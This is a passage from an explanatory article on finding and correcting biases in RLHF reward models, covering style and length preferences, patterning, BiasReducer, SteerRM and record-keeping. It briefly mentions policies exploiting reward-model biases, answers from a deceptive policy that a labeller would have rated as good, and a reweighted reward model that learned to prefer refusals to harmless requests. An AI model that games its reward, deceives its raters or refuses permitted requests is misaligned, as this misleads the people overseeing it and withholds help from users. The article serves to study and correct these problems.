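Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four. They derived this from their curve and didn't test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes using the policy's internal states to update the reward model continuously. As an example, it describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

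New labels help only if the labeller can recognise the problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the teacher would have labelled the deceptive answers as good, and retraining on those labels would have strengthened the error. Some of the new labels therefore have to come from people. Correcting one known bias may not be enough either, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this shifts the optimisation pressure to other biases.

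People can also decide when to stop training. The invented team could save a checkpoint every 100 steps and have its editors compare answers from that checkpoint with answers from the starting policy, without knowing which is which. With 100 comparisons, the editors would notice a large fall in quality but could miss a slow decline. They should also read the highest-scoring answers at each checkpoint. Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores jumped. A jump like that is a good reason to pause training until someone has read the answers.

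## How can the choices in the weights be found and changed?

If the editor in the invented service removes a bad example from the pool, the judge stops using it at the next comparison. Removing a bad pair from the training data has no effect until the team retrains the reward model, and even then the new model may hardly differ from the old one. Suppose the longer answer won 12,000 of the team's 20,000 pairs, or 60%, which gave long answers a bonus of 0.41 in the earlier example. Removing one of those 12,000 pairs lowers the bonus by less than 0.0001. The editor would have to remove 4,000 of these pairs to bring the bonus to zero, and she might find nothing wrong with any of them.

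She can look for a bias like this in the ratings before training, in the scores of the finished model, or in the links between the two.

### Describing the ratings in words

Twenty thousand labels are too many to read, but a language model can help summarise them. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues wrote principles and had a model turn them into labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead derives readable principles from existing labels and uses judge models to evaluate them. A developer can then look for unintended principles, such as "prefer the longer answer".

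A principle can match the raters' labels without being the reason for their choices. Suppose a judge that follows "prefer the answer with an example" reproduces 62% of the invented team's labels, and one that follows "prefer the longer answer" reproduces 61%. Answers with examples tend to be longer, so the two principles usually favor the same answer. The team should look at the pairs where the shorter answer has an example and the longer one doesn't. If the raters chose the shorter answer in 70 of 100 such pairs, they probably care more about examples than about length.

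*What's in My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), which *From Weights to Words* (2026) cites, also aims to describe preference data in readable terms. Such descriptions can reveal a problem before the team pays for training. But they can't show what the base model will add, and a short list of principles may leave out a small group of pairs that has a large effect.

### Testing one feature at a time

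The team can test the trained reward model on answers that differ in one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery. RM-Bench does this for style, using 1,327 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer written in detail and formatted with headings and lists. A language model rewrites every answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

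Three of the nine are the easy pairs mentioned earlier, where a preference for style helps, and three are the hard pairs, where it hurts. In the other three, the normal pairs, the styles match. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all nine, provided the short versions kept everything that made the original answer better or worse.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the corrected Skywork pairs. It was right on 87.6% of easy pairs, 70.6% of normal pairs and 42.4% of hard pairs. On chat questions, accuracy fell from 90.5% on easy pairs to 29.9% on hard ones, so style often outweighed correctness.

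An audit like this needs both pairs where people chose the answer with more of a feature and pairs where they chose the one with less. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 real pairs in which the answer people rejected was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models matched people's choices on an average of only 32.8% of these pairs. But the set leaves out every case where people chose the longer answer, so a reward model that favors length exactly as much as people do could still look biased.

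The other limit is that someone has to think of the feature first. Exhaustive token search can find preferences nobody suspected, but mainly in one-word answers.

### Tracing a preference to its training pairs

Influence functions estimate how a model would behave if one training example had counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For a training pair z and a set of test pairs, the usual estimate is:

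change in test loss ≈ −g_test · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, a list of how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. g_test is the same list for the test pairs. If the two lists point in similar directions, a change that fits z better also lowers the test loss. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far each weight moves. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. Wang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions on reward models to detect biases in individual labellers.

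Wang and colleagues use a related measure called a susceptibility, which avoids H. They add random noise to the trained model's weights while keeping the model close to where training left it, and save 400 slightly different versions. For each version, they record the loss on the training pairs and on groups of RM-Bench pairs. The susceptibility of a test group to a training pair is:

−Cov(loss on the test group, loss on the training pair − average training loss)

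If the versions that do badly on a training pair also do badly on the test group, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then lower the test loss.

The table shows the average susceptibility of chat questions to all the training pairs and to pairs from two of the sources that make up the Skywork data.

| Training pairs | Number | Easy chat pairs | Hard chat pairs |
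|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74,508 | −0.0001 | −0.027 |
| Magpie Ultra | 22,624 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| OffsetBias | 8,304 | +0.026 | −0.074 |

More weight on OffsetBias should make a model rely less on style, and so do better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones. Its pairs were designed to reduce that reliance. For example, one pair responds to a request for a way to reduce water pollution. The preferred answer is a single sentence, and the rejected one is a long formatted list about air pollution.

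Magpie Ultra helps more with easy pairs. An instruction-trained model wrote its preferred answers and a base model wrote the rejected ones, some of which contain stray formatting markers. A reward model can therefore rank many of these pairs correctly from appearance alone. This way of pairing answers looked harmless, but it measurably affected the trained model.

### Reweighting the data and retraining

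Patterning uses the same measurements in reverse. The developer states how the test losses should change, calculates a weight for every training pair that should produce the change, and trains the reward model again on the weighted data. The weight of pair j is:

weight = 1 + α × s_j

The values s_j come from a table of susceptibilities with one row per test group and one column per training pair. A matrix operation called the pseudo-inverse finds the smallest set of changes to the data that would produce the target if all the effects added up. The parameter α sets the strength of the change.

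In their simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues aimed for a higher loss on easy pairs (+2), a lower loss on hard pairs (−2) and a slightly lower loss on normal pairs (−1). They chose these targets and the strength after trying several combinations. Most pairs kept a positive weight. For the 5.3% that got a negative one, the researchers swapped the labels, so the answer the raters had rejected counted as the winner.

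In the second experiment, they set fifteen separate targets, one each for easy, normal and hard pairs in five categories: chat, code, maths, harmful requests that a model should refuse, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. This time, 18.1% of the training pairs had their labels swapped. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
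|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the reward model gained 14.2 points on hard pairs and lost 14.0 on easy ones. It got slightly worse on normal pairs, where style gives no clue. Patterning therefore made the model rely less on style without making it better at judging content. It almost eliminated the gap between easy and hard pairs on chat questions, where the model scored 65.5% and 65.9%, but changed almost nothing on code.

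It also seriously reduced accuracy in one category, harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Accuracy on the easy pairs in this category fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The right choice there is usually a full answer over a short refusal, so the researchers searched the training data for similar pairs and found 2,112 in which the preferred answer was more than twice as long as a refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had swapped labels. Patterning was meant to remove a preference for length, but it had taught the model to prefer refusals.

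To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. The drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the gain on hard pairs stayed about the same. These pairs make up less than 3% of the data, so an editor reading a random sample would hardly have noticed them.

With fifteen targets, the drop in this category was only 1.7 points and overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, more than with three targets. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the results, so some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark. RewardBench 2 is a better check, but it isn't fully independent because they also looked at it when choosing the targets.

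Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new set of targets needs another training run. A developer can reuse the weights within a model family. Weights calculated on Gemma 2 9B with three targets raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Better data can improve accuracy far more than reweighting. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on tens of millions of pairs, gets 93.5% of hard pairs right, but few teams can collect that many.

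The developer has to supply test pairs on which a bias such as "length" changes the result, but doesn't have to name the bias. In practice, somebody must already have suspected the bias to write those pairs.

### Editing the output layer

BiasReducer changes a finished reward model without retraining it. In the formula for a scalar reward model's score, r = w · h + b, it edits only w, the output layer's weights, and leaves h, the internal representation of the text, as it is. For each unwanted attribute, it estimates a direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and then takes away some of the part of w that lies along C:

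w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, the scores no longer rise or fall in a straight line with the measured attribute on the data used to estimate C.

Suppose h has only two numbers, one for accuracy and one for length, and w is (2, 1). If C is (0, 1), the full edit gives (2, 0), and length no longer affects the score. But longer answers in the training data may also have been more accurate, in which case C might be (0.5, 1). The full edit then gives (1.2, −0.6), so accuracy counts for less and length lowers the score. Half the edit gives (1.6, 0.2), which keeps more of the weight on accuracy and a small bonus for length.

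Liu and colleagues limit this loss of accuracy using 13,172 held-out preference pairs. For each attribute, they try twelve values of λ between 0.125 and 2 and keep the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on those pairs by more than 2 percentage points. When they combine edits, the limit applies to the combined effect. Since they choose the strongest edit within the limit, the loss may often be close to 2 points. The limit can also reduce the benefit. For one Llama-based reward model, a single edit at λ = 1 raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 at the strength selected under the limit.

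The developer must name the attributes before learning the edits. Liu and colleagues used seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They trained a small network to recognise each one, using measurable features of the text and, for all but hedging, answers rewritten to have more or less of it. The network's signals correlated with the measured attributes at 0.55 on average, so an edit for "confidence" probably also removes other things.

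For each new set of answers, BiasReducer estimates which attributes affect the scores most and combines up to four edits. This step needs no new labels. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models and includes further training on augmented preference pairs for comparison.

| Test | Original | Further training | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
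| Real pairs where people chose the plainer answer | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench, seven superficial biases | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The first two tests contain only pairs where a preference for style leads to the wrong choice. This matters because the patterned model did worse on easy pairs, and the 2-point limit on ordinary pairs only partly addresses this concern.

The results of training policies are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies on the scores of a Mistral-based reward model, with and without the edits, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess their answers to 100 new prompts. It judged 53% of the Qwen policy's answers needlessly long before training, 74% after training on the original scores, and 58% after training on the edited ones. It also rated their quality slightly higher with the edited scores, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. For the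 Llama policy, the share of needlessly long answers fell from 70% to 55% and quality stayed the same. These differences are encouraging, but the sample is small and no people rated the answers.

Choosing edits separately for each set of answers may produce different versions of w, so that a score of 2.0 in one set doesn't mean the same as a score of 2.0 in another. The invented team would have to keep the same edits for as long as it wanted to compare scores.

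### Suppressing internal features

SteerRM, a method by Sun and colleagues (2026), intervenes earlier in the model, using a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a bulleted list. SteerRM compares formatted and plain versions of the same answer to find the features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features whenever the reward model scores an answer.

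Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM's best result in its main set-up was a gain of 10.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and a loss of 5.5 on easy ones. When Sun and colleagues chose the features using RM-Bench's own answers, their best gain was 13.2 points. These figures are for Llama-based reward models, so they don't show whether SteerRM or patterning is better.

SteerRM needs no training, but it needs an existing sparse autoencoder for the same base model. The developer must also name formatting as the target and supply examples of it. Finding a feature doesn't guarantee a good way to remove its effect. When Liu and colleagues edited w along the direction their own network used to reconstruct an attribute, average accuracy on their three tests rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. A single edit along the direction C gained 6.0 to 15.7 points.

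None of these methods would have found the preference for "freedom" over "love" in Llama-based reward models unless someone had looked for it. It isn't among BiasReducer's seven attributes and is unrelated to formatting. Patterning could target it only after someone had written test pairs about it.

### Keeping the standard readable

A developer can also leave part of the standard outside the weights. Yu and colleagues designed RewardAnything to score several answers to a question against a written principle supplied each time, such as "favour clear, concise language without jargon". It writes out its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. An editor who wants a different standard can rewrite the principle, much as she would swap an example in the pool.

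The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it mainly for matching a reference ranking. Swapping two answers of very different quality lowered the reward more than swapping two that were nearly equal. The developer doesn't have to name a bias before training and can write "ignore length" when the problem appears.

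How a reward model applies a principle still depends on its weights. Even two editors who agree on "be encouraging" can disagree about whether a particular answer is encouraging or patronising. For the researchers' test set, four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored and ranked answers under 50 of the principles, and an algorithm combined their judgements. Two people then checked whether each combined ranking followed its principle. They agreed with each other 89% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept only the rankings that both people accepted, so the test probably contains fewer hard cases than real use would.

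The weights also determine whatever the principle leaves open. If the editor asks for brevity and two answers are equally brief, the model's choice will depend on some other preference from its base model or training data. If she asks for both brevity and completeness without saying which comes first, the balance between them depends on the weights. The team can also reverse a principle, as in the earlier test on health conversations, to check whether it has any effect. The short Python programs that labelled pairs in an earlier example have a similar limit, because anyone can read the labelling rule but not what the student learned from it.

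### What to record

Whichever method the team uses, an outsider can review the reward model only if the team has kept certain records.

| Record | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| Version of the example pool | Which examples guided the judge or the raters |
| Rater instructions and the judge's full prompt | Whether a bias comes from a missing or badly worded sentence |
| Every individual rating, before aggregation | What another rule for disagreement would have produced |
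| Exclusions, with reasons | Which kinds of answer the model never saw |
| Base model and training settings | Which preferences may be older than the ratings |
| Split between training and test data | Whether the test questions were really new |
| Known failures | Where not to rely on the scores |

Even one of these can be useful. Because the Skywork dataset records where each pair came from, Wang and colleagues could trace 1,956 of the 2,112 refusal pairs to a single source, the safety dataset WildGuard. Liu and colleagues document their exclusions and split in enough detail for someone else to check. They started with 77,004 Skywork pairs, removed about 10,000 that overlapped with their tests, and used 53,678 for training and 13,172 for validation.

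Training settings can change the data without anyone noticing. In Wang and colleagues' first run, 2,504 pairs had prompts so long that the software cut the text off before the answers began, so the model received identical text for both answers in each pair. The researchers noticed because all these pairs had exactly the same susceptibilities. The problem depended on the length limit in their software, so the dataset's documentation could not have revealed it.

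Information is most often missing from the start of the process. Many public datasets omit raters' criteria and reasons, according to Yu and colleagues. If a dataset gives only the winner of each pair, a reviewer can't try a different rule for combining the votes. Some developers don't release the reward model at all. Yu and colleagues cite SALMON, an earlier reward model that followed written instructions. Its developers released the policy they trained with it, but not the reward model's weights or training data, so nobody outside the team could run any of the tests described here.

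A release needs to list known failures separately for each kind of question, because an overall score can hide a large drop on one kind. After patterning with three targets, accuracy on RM-Bench fell by only 0.4 points overall, but by 44 points on easy pairs about harmless requests that sound dangerous.
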